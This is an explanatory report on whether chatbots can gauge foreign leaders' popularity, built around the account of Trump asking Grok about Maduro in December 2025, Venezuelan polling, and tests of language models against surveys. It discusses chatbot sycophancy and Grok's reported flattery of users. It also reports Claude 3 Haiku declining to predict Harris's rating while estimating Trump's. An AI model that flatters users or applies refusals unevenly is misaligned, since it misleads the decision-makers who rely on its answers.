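# How reliable are chatbots when officials ask them how popular a foreign leader is?

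## What it means to ask a chatbot whether a leader is popular

A chatbot answers questions in ordinary language using a large language model, a system trained on a vast body of text to produce plausible text of its own. Politicians and officials have begun to ask chatbots questions that they used to ask embassies, pollsters and intelligence analysts, such as whether a foreign president is popular, what people would do if the president fell, and whether they would support a foreign government that set out to remove the president. In the best-known example, Donald Trump asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in December 2025 how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, according to a Time magazine account relayed in La Verdad's *Time revela que Trump consultó a la IA Grok* (2026).

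Chatbots are now an ordinary tool in politics. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, posted answers from Google's Gemini in October 2026 to defend a decision about who attends cabinet meetings, according to The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026). Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he uses ChatGPT for a "second opinion", according to Min (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren uses ChatGPT to look up demographic information, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026).

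Much less is public about what officials type. *GovChat*, a collection of 3,216 chatbot conversations obtained from American state and local governments, classifies about a fifth of them as policy analysis. Even less is public at national level. A freedom of information request in Britain produced seven questions that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT, including one about which podcasts to appear on; the government then rejected wider requests as "vexatious", as AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* recounts. So nobody outside government can say how often officials ask about foreign leaders or how they word the question, though the wording matters a good deal, beginning with the word "popular".

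### What "popular" can mean

Pollsters have no single measure of popularity. They ask several different questions, and each gives its own number.

| Measure | A typical question |
|---|---|
| Approval | Is the president doing the job well or badly? |
| Trust | How much do you trust the president? |
| Favourability | Is your opinion of the president favourable or unfavourable? |
| Vote intention | Whom would you vote for if the election were this Sunday? |
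| Wish to see the leader gone | Should the president leave office? |
| Support for a way of removing the leader | Would you support an early election, a prosecution, a coup or foreign troops to bring that about? |

An approval rating is the share of people who tell a pollster that the leader is doing the job well. Someone can approve of a leader's work and still distrust the leader, or disapprove and still vote for the leader because the rivals look worse. Polls of vote intention also split people among several candidates, so 35% may be enough for a large lead even though it would be a poor approval rating.

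The widest gap is usually between the share of people who dislike a leader and the share who support a particular way of removing that leader. Suppose that in a country of 100 adults, 80 dislike the president and 30 want foreign troops to remove the president. Even if all 30 are among the 80, the other 50 dislike the president but don't want the troops. If a chatbot correctly reports that the president is deeply unpopular, an official may still wrongly conclude that most adults support an invasion.

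How people would react afterwards is a separate question. Some of those 50 might cheer the outcome even though they had opposed the means, and others might take up arms. Crowds are a poor guide to how many people would react each way, because 50,000 people can fill a city's main square and still be 0.25% of a country's 20 million adults.

### How a poll arrives at a number

Santhanam (2022), in *What polling does — and doesn't — tell us*, compares a poll to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough. The spoonful represents the whole pot only if the soup has been stirred, and random selection serves that purpose in polling. For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, and nobody can volunteer. An opt-in poll takes whoever answers an advertisement or signs up for a reward. Opt-in polls may have errors twice as large on average as those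 of probability-based polls, according to Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024).

Even a random sample will differ a little from the country by chance. The margin of error says by how much. For a share *p* among *n* people, at the customary 95% level of confidence, it is

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a pollster surveys 1,000 people and half approve of the leader, *p* × (1 − *p*) is 0.25. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00025, the square root of that is 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. If the pollster repeated the survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would be within 3.1 points of the true figure. The formula does not include population size, so a sample of 1,000 works about as well for India as for Uruguay.

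The margin of error is larger for small groups within the sample. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives a margin of 8 points for a group of about 160 people. The margin is also larger for changes over time. If a leader's approval goes from 42% to 39% between two polls of 1,000 people each, the margin on the difference is a little over 4 points, so the fall may be due to chance.

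Some people answer surveys more readily than others, and pollsters correct for this by weighting the responses. Suppose graduates are a quarter of a country's adults but half of the sample, and that 60% of graduates approve of the leader against 20% of everyone else. The raw approval rating is 40%. If the pollster counts each graduate as half a person and each non-graduate as one and a half, the rating drops to 30%. Pollsters have to judge which characteristics to weight by. In 2016 Nate Cohn of The New York Times gave five pollsters the same raw data, and their results differed by up to 5 points, according to The Straits Times' *It’s called ‘silicon sampling’ and it’s going to ruin public opinion polling*.

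Polls also differ in mode, the way the question reaches people, such as an interviewer at the door, a telephone call, a web form or an app. The mode limits who can take part, since people without internet access cannot fill in an online survey. It also affects what people say, because some give a live interviewer the answer that sounds respectable, which pollsters call social desirability bias.

The published margin covers none of this, only random sampling error. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, Morris compared 10,443 American election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results. About 23% missed by more than the theoretical margin, compared with the 5% expected from chance alone, and Morris suggests reading a stated margin of 3 points as closer to 6. Unlike those polls, a survey on whether people approve of their president or would accept foreign troops can't be checked against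 an election result.

### Why repression makes polling harder

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, requires in *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) that people take part without coercion, that they may refuse any question, and that pollsters protect their identities. A pollster cannot honestly promise to protect identities where a government can seize the files or question the interviewers, and respondents know it. Independent firms may be unable to work there at all. Pew Research Center notes that in nations without robust polling, the head of government can decree what citizens want.

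Drawing the sample gets harder too. Some regions may be closed to interviewers, and people who have fled the country drop off the lists. Opponents of the government may hang up more often than its supporters do. Weighting by age and education cannot correct for this, because even among people of the same age and education, those who hang up would be less supportive than those who answer. A mild version of this problem exists in democracies. After American polls overstated Joe Biden's lead in 2020, AAPOR investigated and found no evidence that respondents had lied, but considered it plausible that Trump's voters had been less willing to take part, as Santhanam reports.

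Fear also leads to preference falsification, in which people give a safe public answer that differs from their private view. Suppose 40% of a population really approve of the leader, and a third of the rest say they do to stay out of trouble. A poll would then show 60% approval. Interviewing 10,000 people instead of 1,000 would narrow the margin of error to about 1 point, but the estimate would still be about 20 points too high.

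### Where a chatbot's answer comes from

When an official asks a chatbot outright what share of a population supports its leader, the reply is a direct estimate based on existing polls, news reports and other text, not on new interviews. The chatbot can recall this material, retrieve it, or use it to simulate respondents.

When the model answers without searching, it relies on recall rather than looking up stored polls. Training has adjusted billions of internal numbers so that the model predicts text well, and a figure that appeared often in the training text is likely to appear in an answer. The answer may reproduce one real poll, blend several from different years, or give a number that merely fits the general tone of the coverage. All three read equally fluently. The model has less to draw on for countries with few polls, and Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI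 Integration in Survey Research*, warn of bias and misrepresentation for populations that researchers have under-measured.

Recall also stops at the training cut-off, the date after which a model has learned nothing unless it searches for new material, while public opinion keeps changing. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports surveys of real people in which Trump's approval among American adults fell from 47% in February 2025 to 34% in April 2026. A model whose training text ended in the spring of 2025 could recall the first figure but not the second.

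With retrieval, the chatbot searches for web pages or social media posts and reads them before it answers. This gets around the cut-off and gives the user sources to check, but it also passes on any errors in those sources. Gulf News' *‘Fake’ pollsters hit US midterms* reported that in October 2026 a self-described American polling firm, Wedgewood Polls, admitted that it had made up most of its data. By then, The New York Times had included 15 of the firm's surveys in a database of polls, and a chatbot that reads such a database can take in the invented numbers. Social media posts are an unweighted opt-in sample because they come only from people who chose to post, and in a police state the people who post freely may mostly live abroad.

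A chatbot's answer can also leave out much of what its source reported. AAPOR's code requires pollsters to publish the exact question, the dates, the mode, the sample, the weighting and the sponsor. Rothschild and colleagues caution that AI summaries of survey findings can lose the uncertainty and the caveats. A chatbot could accurately report that "about 80% disapprove" without telling the reader that the figure comes from a two-year-old telephone poll paid for by the opposition.

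The remaining route, simulating respondents, takes deliberate effort, and an official who types a question into a chat window will not normally get an answer produced this way. In this method, also called silicon sampling, a researcher instructs the model to play many invented people in turn, asks each the same question, and adds up the replies as if they were a poll. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a careful version, in which every member of a real survey panel has a "digital twin", an artificial respondent with that person's characteristics. Because each twin stands for a known individual, the researchers can weight the answers and break them down by party or age, as they would with real people's answers.

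But Pew started with thousands of real Americans who had already filled in its questionnaires. For a country without such a panel, whoever builds the simulation has to invent the people from census tables and guesswork. The formula above also can't measure how far the model's answers are from the country's real opinion. For 10,000 simulated citizens, it gives a margin of error of 1 point, which reflects only how consistently the model repeats itself.

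AAPOR's code states that respondents are human beings and that data created by AI should not be called a "poll" or "survey". Not everyone complies. The Straits Times noted that the news site Axios had to add a clarification after citing findings on trust in doctors that turned out to come from a simulation by the start-up Aaru. The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne expected many more such products and explained in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) that it would leave them out. Once synthetic results are published, another chatbot can retrieve them and report them as public opinion.

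However the chatbot arrives at its answer, the accuracy of that answer is limited by the reports and polls behind it. The answer may well be more accurate than a single one of them, just as an average of ten polls is more accurate than most of the ten, but only if there are ten polls and their errors run in different directions. If fear has led people to overstate their support in all ten, the average will also be too high, and a model that has read them all has no independent way to detect the error.

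### How the question bends the answer

The person asking can also distort the answer, through sycophancy or framing. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the user seems to believe or want to hear. Framing is the effect of a question's wording and assumptions on the answer. AlgorithmWatch argues that checking an answer for false statements may miss both problems, because a slanted answer can consist entirely of true statements.

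The wording of a question also affects how people answer polls, which is one reason pollsters have to publish their exact wording. An official who repeats a chatbot's answer doesn't have to publish the question. In the South Korean dispute, opposition politicians asked Gemini their own questions and got answers that contradicted President Lee's, and one of them accused Lee of framing what he asked to get the answer he wanted, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*.

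An official who asks a chatbot "Why do people there want the president gone?" is assuming that they do, and inviting a list of reasons. The official could instead ask "What share of adults approved of the president in the latest independent poll, who ran it, when, and how were people interviewed?", which has an answer that a reader can look up. For some countries, the correct answer is that no such poll exists.

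## Trump's question to Grok about Maduro, December 2025

In December 2025 Donald Trump spent hours of a secret Oval Office meeting with Elon Musk asking Grok about his own presidency and legacy. Trump, who was then ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats he accused of smuggling drugs, also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Maduro in Caracas and took him to New York. Celebrations followed, and officials said Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious".

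### What Time reported, and what remains unknown

The story comes from "What Trump Has Built", a profile by Eric Cortellessa that Time published on 1 October 2026. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the passage, which is only a few sentences long. For Grok's answer, Time relied on one unnamed official who was in the room. The official probably spoke to Time for the profile, after the raid had happened. People who know how something turned out tend to remember predictions as closer to the outcome than they were, so the official could easily have forgotten the first half of a reply such as "reactions would be mixed, though many would celebrate".

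Nobody has published a transcript. Time paraphrased both the question and the answer, so Trump may have asked something neutral or something closer to "Venezuelans would love it if we got rid of Maduro, right?" It is also unknown which version of Grok he used and whether it searched for that month's news or relied on its training data. Earlier messages may have affected the answer too, because chatbots normally take them into account, and here they may have been a long discussion of Trump's legacy. Grok has a record of flattering its users, but without a transcript nobody can tell whether it did so here.

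Time's article included no response from the White House, Musk or xAI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026). On 29 October two senior House Democrats, Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin, asked Trump to preserve his chatbot conversations. They argue that a president's prompts and the chatbot's replies are presidential records, which belong to the public by law, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Ranking Members Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin Demand White House Preserve Trump’s* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (2026) reports that they also wanted a closed-door briefing by 11 November.

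The Democrats' press release refers to reports that Trump "sought advice" from Grok on military action, which goes further than Time's report that he asked for a prediction. El Español's *Trump preguntó a Grok, la IA de Musk, un mes antes* (2026) points out that Time does not report that Grok recommended capturing Maduro.

There is no evidence that the answer influenced the decision, and there is some reason to doubt that it mattered much. El Español reports that Trump had watched special forces rehearse an assault on Maduro's bunker in June, more than half a year before the raid. By mid-October, The New York Times was reporting that the administration had authorised covert CIA action in Venezuela, according to the references in *Aftermath of US intervention*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). Preparations were well under way by the time of the meeting. A reassuring answer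 could still have made it easier to give the final order, but only the people involved could know whether it did.

### Was Maduro deeply unpopular?

The reported answer combines a description of public opinion in December 2025 with a prediction about a later event, and the two need different evidence. The best evidence for the description is the presidential election of July 2024.

The government had banned the main opposition leader, María Corina Machado, from running, so a former diplomat, Edmundo González, stood in her place. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner. But observers had collected and published more than 80% of the voting tallies, which gave González 67% and Maduro 30%, according to *Venezuelans Welcome U.S. Intervention, But Hope for a Rapid Democratic Transition Post-Maduro* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. Ballots are secret, so fear should distort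 votes less than interview answers. The tallies measure votes rather than approval, though, and they were 17 months old when Trump asked his question.

Maduro did better in a more recent Gallup poll, which found that 37% of Venezuelan adults approved of him. The poll ran from 4 June to 4 July 2025, before the American military build-up in the Caribbean. Gallup's *Decade of Distress Clouds Venezuela's Future* reports that 39% approved of the country's leadership in general, about double the 20% of 2015. Some of that recovery may have been real, since economic growth had returned in 2022 and the share of Venezuelans who thought their local economy was improving had risen from 13% in 2020 to 42%.

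An approval rating of 37% would be unremarkable in a democracy. In the surveys described earlier, 34% of American adults approved of Trump in April 2026. But in Venezuela, some people who disapproved of Maduro probably told Gallup's interviewers that they approved. If 25% of adults really approved of him, and one in six of the others gave this safe answer, the poll would show 25 + 75/6 = 37.5%. Nobody knows the true share of safe answers, so this only illustrates how little preference falsification would be needed to produce a rating of about 37%.

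Maduro polled much worse once he was out of power. In late January 2026, the American firm Gold Glove Consulting surveyed 1,000 people, and about four in five had an unfavourable impression of him, according to *Venezuelans Hopeful, But Desire Quicker Transition*, a set of slides by the firm's pollster, Mark Feierstein (2026). The difference from Gallup's result may be partly because Gallup asked about approval and Gold Glove asked about favourability. Timing may also have played a part. Maduro was awaiting trial in New York by then, and people may have felt freer to criticise him or less inclined to stand by a leader who had lost.

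The description was broadly right. On all of these measures, most Venezuelans did not support Maduro, and the vote tallies alone justified calling him unpopular. "Deeply" is more debatable, because the latest approval rating available in December 2025, from the middle of that year, was 37%. A more useful answer would have given that rating, added that fear had probably inflated it, and said that Maduro lost the last election by about two to one according to the published tallies. It would also have mentioned his loyal minority. In Gold Glove's survey, 17% still called themselves Chavistas, supporters of the movement founded by Maduro's predecessor, Hugo Chávez.

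### Who celebrated, and where

The prediction that "many" Venezuelans would celebrate was almost certain to come true, even if most of the country was furious. Gallup estimates that roughly 8 million people have left Venezuela since 2015, compared with about 30 million still there. If one emigrant in a hundred had celebrated and nobody in Venezuela had, that would still have been 80,000 people.

Time reports that celebrations broke out "in the streets" without specifying where. The best-documented celebrations were abroad. CBS News' *Survey shows strong support for U.S. role in Venezuela after Maduro's removal* describes Venezuelans in Doral and Miami waving flags and chanting for liberty. Caracas Chronicles' *The Gruesome Lessons that Maduro’s Capture Teach the World* (2026) reports that Venezuelans took to the streets "across the world". The Democrats' letter to Trump also refers to exiles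 in the United States, according to Tech Times UK.

New Lines Magazine's *After Maduro’s Capture, Venezuelans Now Live in Fear and Uncertainty* (2026) contrasts the celebrations abroad with the worries of people in Venezuela. Its photograph from 3 January shows pro-government paramilitaries guarding the entrance to a Caracas neighbourhood. In the following days, the security forces went after anyone they suspected of supporting Maduro's removal, according to WLRN's *Poll shows Venezuelans are grateful to Trump* (2026). A month later, *Hopes and fears in Venezuela one month after Maduro capture* (Hummel and Algarra, 2026) found a mixture of relief, anger and loyalty in Caracas.

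If Trump took the celebrations as proof that Grok had understood Venezuela, he was probably relying largely on pictures of people who no longer lived there. Grok's prediction could still have been right. People in Caracas had good reason to stay indoors however pleased they were, so neither the quiet streets there nor the crowds in Florida are good evidence of opinion inside Venezuela. Polls are needed to measure that.

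### What Venezuelans thought of American force before the raid

Before the raid, Venezuelans "broadly oppose[d]" an American invasion, according to GZERO Media's *Graphic Truth*. But in November 2025 the Venezuelan news site La Gran Aldea (2025) described a study which concluded that most people regarded American action as legitimate, largely because Maduro had refused to accept the 2024 result and had persecuted his opponents. The study illustrated this conclusion with quotations from participants, which help explain why people hold a view but are weak evidence of how many do.

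The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because someone could reasonably dread an invasion but accept the operation of 3 January. An invasion means foreign troops holding territory, probably for years. The operation was a pre-dawn raid that removed Maduro and left most of his government in place.

Gold Glove's January survey shows the same pattern after the raid had succeeded militarily and removed Maduro. Venezuelans supported the capture by 55% to 34%, but only 43% favoured deploying American troops to the country, while 48% opposed it. Among independents, 50% supported the capture and 40% supported sending troops.

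### Polls taken after the raid

Pollsters could reach emigrants almost immediately. Panel Ciudadano UDD (2026), a polling project at a Chilean university, surveyed 403 Venezuelans between the night of 3 January and the following afternoon. Reliable figures from inside Venezuela took longer. The local firm Meganálisis began telephoning on 6 January, according to the Miami Herald's *Majority of Venezuelans thank Trump, but don’t believe he runs their country* (2026). Premise, a company that surveys people through a mobile app, ran a poll for The Economist from 9 January, which the Latin Times summarised. Gold Glove's survey at the end of the month was the first to interview people in person.

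| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Mode and sample | What the question measured | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meganálisis | 6–11 January | Telephone, 1,006 people | Gratitude to Trump for removing Maduro | 92% grateful | Miami Herald, CBS News |
| Premise | 9–13 January | Mobile app, 600 people, weighted by age and sex | Support for or opposition to the capture | 13% opposed; accounts of support differ | Latin Times |
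| Gold Glove | 24–30 January | Face to face, 1,000 people | Support for or opposition to the capture | 55% for, 34% against | Feierstein |

Accounts of the Premise survey give incompatible figures for support. CiberCuba (2026) reports 80%, while Hungarian Conservative's *70 Per Cent of Venezuelans Think the Country Will Be Better Off* reports a little over 50%. If 80% were in favour and 13% against, almost everyone took a side, but if only about 50% were in favour, more than a third gave no clear view, and in a police state some of those people may have been hiding one. A chatbot that retrieved only one of these articles would have presented its figure as the result of The Economist's poll, and nothing on the page would have shown that another article gave a different figure.

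Even without Premise, Gold Glove's 55% and Meganálisis's 92% differ by 37 points, far too much for chance to explain in samples of about 1,000.

Much of the gap probably comes from how the questions were worded. A Venezuelan who thought the United States had no right to bomb Caracas might still be thankful that Maduro was gone, and would answer yes to Meganálisis and perhaps no to Gold Glove. Other pollsters used different wording. Panel Ciudadano UDD asked whether people were for or against "the action of the United States in Venezuela", which could cover both the bombing and the plans for Venezuelan oil. AtlasIntel's *La intervención de EE.UU. en Venezuela* (2026), an online survey for Bloomberg, asked whether people approved of the military operation that "arrested" Maduro on charges related to drug trafficking. That wording gives a legal reason for the operation and describes it as police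 work.

Samples matter too, because opinion on the capture followed party lines. In Gold Glove's survey, 86% of people who identified with the opposition supported the capture, compared with 50% of independents and 7% of Chavistas. Those groups made up 37%, 42% and 17% of the sample, so they contribute

0.37 × 86 + 0.42 × 50 + 0.17 × 7 ≈ 54

of the 55 points, and the few people outside the three groups account for the rest. Suppose another pollster reached too many opposition supporters, so that the shares were 56%, 35% and 5%. The same opinions would then produce about 66%. But even a sample consisting entirely of opposition supporters would stop at 86%, still short of 92%. A lopsided sample could therefore explain part of the gap between the two polls but not all of it.

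Gold Glove has the best evidence that its sample was balanced, because the votes its respondents reported casting in 2024 matched the independently published tallies. Premise weighted only by age and sex, which would not correct for a shortage of Chavistas or of people without smartphones. The Miami Herald reports that Meganálisis needed more than 15,000 call attempts to get 1,006 usable interviews, nearly twice as many attempts as in earlier periods. The people who agreed to discuss politics with a stranger by phone days after the raid may well have been bolder or more enthusiastic than those who hung up.

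Fear may also have lowered Gold Glove's figure. More than two-thirds of its respondents felt little or no comfort talking about politics with their neighbours. According to CSIS, 73% of the opposition and 80% of independents felt this way, while 68% of Chavistas felt at ease. An interviewer at the door knows where the respondent lives, and the security forces were hunting for supporters of the raid, so the people most likely to support the capture had the most reason to hide their opinion. In the Meganálisis survey, 84% believed that the authorities could arrest them for publicly expressing opposition. The firm's president, Rubén Chirinos, told the Miami Herald that people answer surveys because they are anonymous, but some of those who hung up may not have believed that their answers would be anonymous.

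Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. Meganálisis started calling three days after the raid. Gold Glove's interviewers started three weeks after it, so Venezuelans had had more time to see that Maduro's vice-president was running the country and that his interior and defence ministers were still in office.

The polls suggest that a majority of Venezuelans at home supported the capture. Given the effect of fear, the true share may have been somewhat above 55%, but there is little reason to think it was near 92%. Gold Glove's survey deserves the most weight, but it is only one survey. The CSIS article does not independently confirm it, because Feierstein co-wrote that article.

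The prediction was reasonably accurate if "celebrate" includes private relief. Gold Glove found that 83% of Venezuelans were optimistic about the country's future. But a third opposed the capture, and nothing in Grok's reported answer indicated a minority that large.

### How much one correct prediction proves

Trump reportedly concluded from all this that Grok was ingenious. A small calculation shows why that was premature. Suppose that an adviser doesn't know whether a source is a good analyst or a flatterer who always predicts what the president would like to happen, and considers the two equally likely. Suppose also that celebrations follow the fall of a hated ruler 80% of the time. The flatterer predicts celebrations every time and is right 80% of the time. The analyst thinks about each case and is right 90% of the time. After one correct prediction, the probability that the source is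 the analyst is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53

The correct prediction has raised the probability that the adviser is dealing with the analyst only from 50% to 53%, because the flatterer would probably have made it too. It would take 19 correct predictions in a row, on separate questions of the same kind, to raise the probability to 90%. A wrong prediction would be more informative. The analyst is wrong 10% of the time and the flatterer 20%, so one mistake would lower the probability from 50% to 33%.

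The percentages are invented, but the result depends mainly on how often the flatterer would be right by luck. If the president hopes for a reaction that happens in only 20% of such cases, the flatterer is right 20% of the time. An analyst who is still right 90% of the time would then earn much more credit from one correct answer, which would raise the probability that the source is the analyst from 50% to 82%. To find out whether a chatbot knows anything about Venezuela, an official should therefore ask questions whose true answers may be unwelcome, such as whether most Venezuelans would want American troops in their country, or whether they would accept Maduro's vice-president as his successor.

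The apparent success may also reflect selection, because officials tend to remember and retell the predictions that came true. Trump questioned Grok for hours, but only one prediction has become public, and it was correct. If Grok had made ten yes-or-no predictions that afternoon by tossing a coin, the chance of at least one being right would have been 99.9%. A fair test would have required someone to record every prediction beforehand, with a probability and a clear criterion for what would count as wrong.

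Misreading a success can affect later decisions. According to a summary by the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI (2026), Cortellessa argues that the raid convinced Trump that daring moves work where caution has failed, and that he had become overconfident by the time the United States attacked Iran. Cortellessa's argument is about the raid, not the chatbot, but a president who believes Grok was right about Venezuela has a reason to trust its next answer about a different country, where it may have less information and far more may depend on how people react.

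### What the reported answer left out

Time reports Grok's answer in a single sentence, though the full reply may have been longer. That sentence covers how people would feel about Maduro's departure but not what they would want next, which soon diverged from American policy.

The most important omission was who would govern. After the raid, presidential duties passed to Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice-president, while the defence minister insisted that Maduro was still the rightful leader, as Fortune (2026) reported. Trump backed Rodríguez and claimed that Machado lacked the support to lead. The pollsters who disagreed about the capture agreed that this was wrong:

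- AtlasIntel found that 51.6% of people in Venezuela wanted Machado to take over and 14% wanted Rodríguez, according to Political Wire (2026).
- Premise found that 10% wanted Rodríguez to complete Maduro's term, which runs to 2031, and that more than a third wanted González to become president immediately.
- Meganálisis found that 78% would vote for Machado and that 94% rejected Rodríguez as leader of the transition.
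- Gold Glove found that Machado's coalition would beat Rodríguez by 67% to 25%.

Opinion of Rodríguez also depended on the measure. In Gold Glove's survey, 23% had a favourable impression of her and 73% an unfavourable one. Yet 37% rated her performance as good or excellent and 41% as bad or very bad, as the Latin Times reports. Some Venezuelans evidently disliked her but still thought she was doing an acceptable job. A chatbot could cite this poll to describe her as either widely rejected or fairly evenly rated.

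Most Venezuelans also wanted a vote soon. In Gold Glove's survey, 68% thought elections should take place within a year. Two-thirds of Premise's respondents wanted a new presidential election, and 91% of those wanted it within a year, or about 60% of the whole sample. More than three-quarters of Chavistas, however, preferred to wait at least a year, and 58% preferred 2030. U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress that stability was "objective number one" and resisted calls for an electoral timetable, according to CSIS.

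The people who had enforced Maduro's rule remained after his removal. WLRN reported that in mid-January almost 900 political prisoners were still being held, and that human rights monitors had confirmed fewer than a hundred releases since the raid. By late February the government had freed hundreds, many of them subject to travel bans or gag orders. Gold Glove's respondents thought security had worsened since 3 January. An answer about celebrations would not have prepared an official for these conditions, though they directly affect whether people would feel safer after the capture.

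Views of the United States were more divided than the gratitude suggested. More than half of Premise's respondents thought better of the United States after the raid, and almost half supported some form of temporary American government, while 18% opposed it. In the Meganálisis survey, over 90% considered the United States Venezuela's best ally, yet 53% believed it cared more about oil than about human rights. Gold Glove's respondents were less positive, with favourable ratings of both the United States and Trump in the mid-forties and slightly higher unfavourable ratings. Their support for American demands varied widely, with 92% approving of stopping the flow of drugs, 68% of expelling Cuban and Iranian advisers, and 53% of ending sales of sanctioned oil to American adversaries.

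The goodwill of January did not extend to everything Washington did afterwards. By the end of April, a new poll had found that Venezuelans' opinion of Rodríguez and of Trump's support for her was at "rock bottom", according to WLRN's *Poll finds Venezuelans' view of Delcy Rodríguez — and Trump's support of her* (2026).

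## Tests of language models against national opinion surveys

A single correct prediction about Venezuela is weak evidence that a chatbot can accurately describe foreign public opinion. Since 2023, researchers have gathered stronger evidence by asking language models hundreds of survey questions and comparing the answers with those of real respondents. Most of this work concerns policy, values or voting, and much of it covers only the United States. Very few studies have tested approval of a named leader. The two most direct tests concern American politicians, whose ratings pollsters publish frequently.

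### Estimates for Harris and Trump

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) uses data from an earlier project that questioned a dozen chatbots and search tools almost daily during the 2024 presidential campaign. The prompt asked what percentage of voters would tell an exit poll, a survey of people who have just voted, that they had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The paper compares the replies of nine set-ups, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, with five polls from July to October 2024, each of between 1,023 and 2,496 people.

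All nine models overestimated Harris's popularity. Her favourable and unfavourable ratings were nearly equal in the polls, but the median model estimate of her favourable rating was about 60%, some 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo put it above 80%. The errors for Trump were mostly 5 to 10 points, and their direction depended on which poll was used for comparison. Three of the five polls covered all adults rather than voters, which makes the comparison inexact but can't explain a gap of 30 points.

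Parikh and colleagues suspect that the models did so much worse on Harris because of their training text. Journalists had written about Trump constantly for a decade, while Harris had only recently become a candidate. If so, the models may also do worse on a foreign president whom the English-language press rarely covers.

Web search did not cure the bias. The set-ups with search changed their answers more often but erred in the same direction. Some models without search hardly changed at all, and GPT-4o gave the same figure for Trump throughout. Claude 3 Haiku declined to predict Harris's rating, on the grounds that it should avoid partisan predictions, yet gave figures for Trump. (All of these are estimates of voters' opinions. How favourably the models themselves describe a leader is a separate question.)

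In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) simulated survey respondents with GPT-5.4. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from American census data and used about 15,000 interviews by Verasight, which published the study, to assign each person a probable party, ideology and 2024 vote. The model then estimated how likely each person was to give each possible answer to 16 questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but it published its prompts and the error for every question.

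The simulated approval rating for Trump was off by 2.1 points, about as close as a repeat poll of the same size would have come. The average error across the 16 questions was 6.6 points. The error was 9.2 points on deporting all undocumented immigrants and 12.8 points on how much people had heard about the January raid in Venezuela.

Approval of an American president may be close to the easiest question to test a language model on. Party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95% of the variation in the answers, and pollsters have published thousands of results for models to learn from. An official who asks about a foreign leader seldom has 15,000 recent interviews to build on, and some countries don't even have a trustworthy record of how people voted.

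### How researchers measure the error

Morris and colleagues report the mean absolute error, which is the gap between the survey and the estimate, averaged over the possible answers. Suppose a survey asks how well a president is doing the job. A researcher asks a model to estimate the result directly, then has it play 1,000 invented citizens. The numbers below are invented.

| Answer | Survey | Direct estimate | Simulated respondents |
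|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly approve | 15% | 12% | 2% |
| Somewhat approve | 25% | 23% | 36% |
| Somewhat disapprove | 20% | 27% | 50% |
| Strongly disapprove | 40% | 38% | 12% |
| Mean absolute error | | 3.5 points | 20.5 points |

The direct estimate is off by 3, 2, 7 and 2 points, an average of 3.5. The simulation is off by 13, 11, 30 and 28 points, an average of 20.5. Guessing 25% for every answer would have been more accurate than the simulation, with an average error of 7.5 points.

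But if the researcher reports only total approval, the simulation looks better than the direct estimate. Approval is 40% in the survey, 38% in the simulation and 35% in the direct estimate. Yet the simulation missed that 40% of people strongly disapprove of the president, which would matter more to an official planning for unrest than total approval.

Many studies instead use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps. It is the share of answers that would have to change for the estimate to match the survey. Here it is 7% for the direct estimate and 41% for the simulation.

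### Why more simulated respondents do not help

Ten times as many simulated citizens would not rescue the last column of the table. The typical error of any such estimate has two parts:

√(bias² + *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

The bias is the error that would remain however many replies the researcher collected. The rest of the error is due to chance and shrinks as the number of replies grows. If 40% of the country strongly disapproves, an unbiased random sample has a typical error of 1.5 points with 1,000 interviews and 0.5 points with 10,000. The simulation puts strong disapproval at 12%, a bias of 28 points, so its typical error is 28.02 points with 1,000 simulated citizens and 28.00 with 10,000.

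Enlarging a simulated sample does not add new people's opinions the way extra interviews do, because every reply comes from the same model and reflects the same errors about the country. When Morris and colleagues increased their simulated sample from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. Combining GPT with Claude barely changed the error either, which suggests that the two models make similar mistakes.

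### Estimating opinion and acting it out

The idea of simulated respondents became popular in 2023, when Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real American survey respondents and found that its answers to political questions correlated with one another much as people's do. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) reviews the problems that other teams soon found. Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models with surveys from many countries and found that naming a country in the prompt changed the models' answers but did not make them match the answers of people in that country. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that simulated respondents varied too little and that the results depended on the wording of the prompt.

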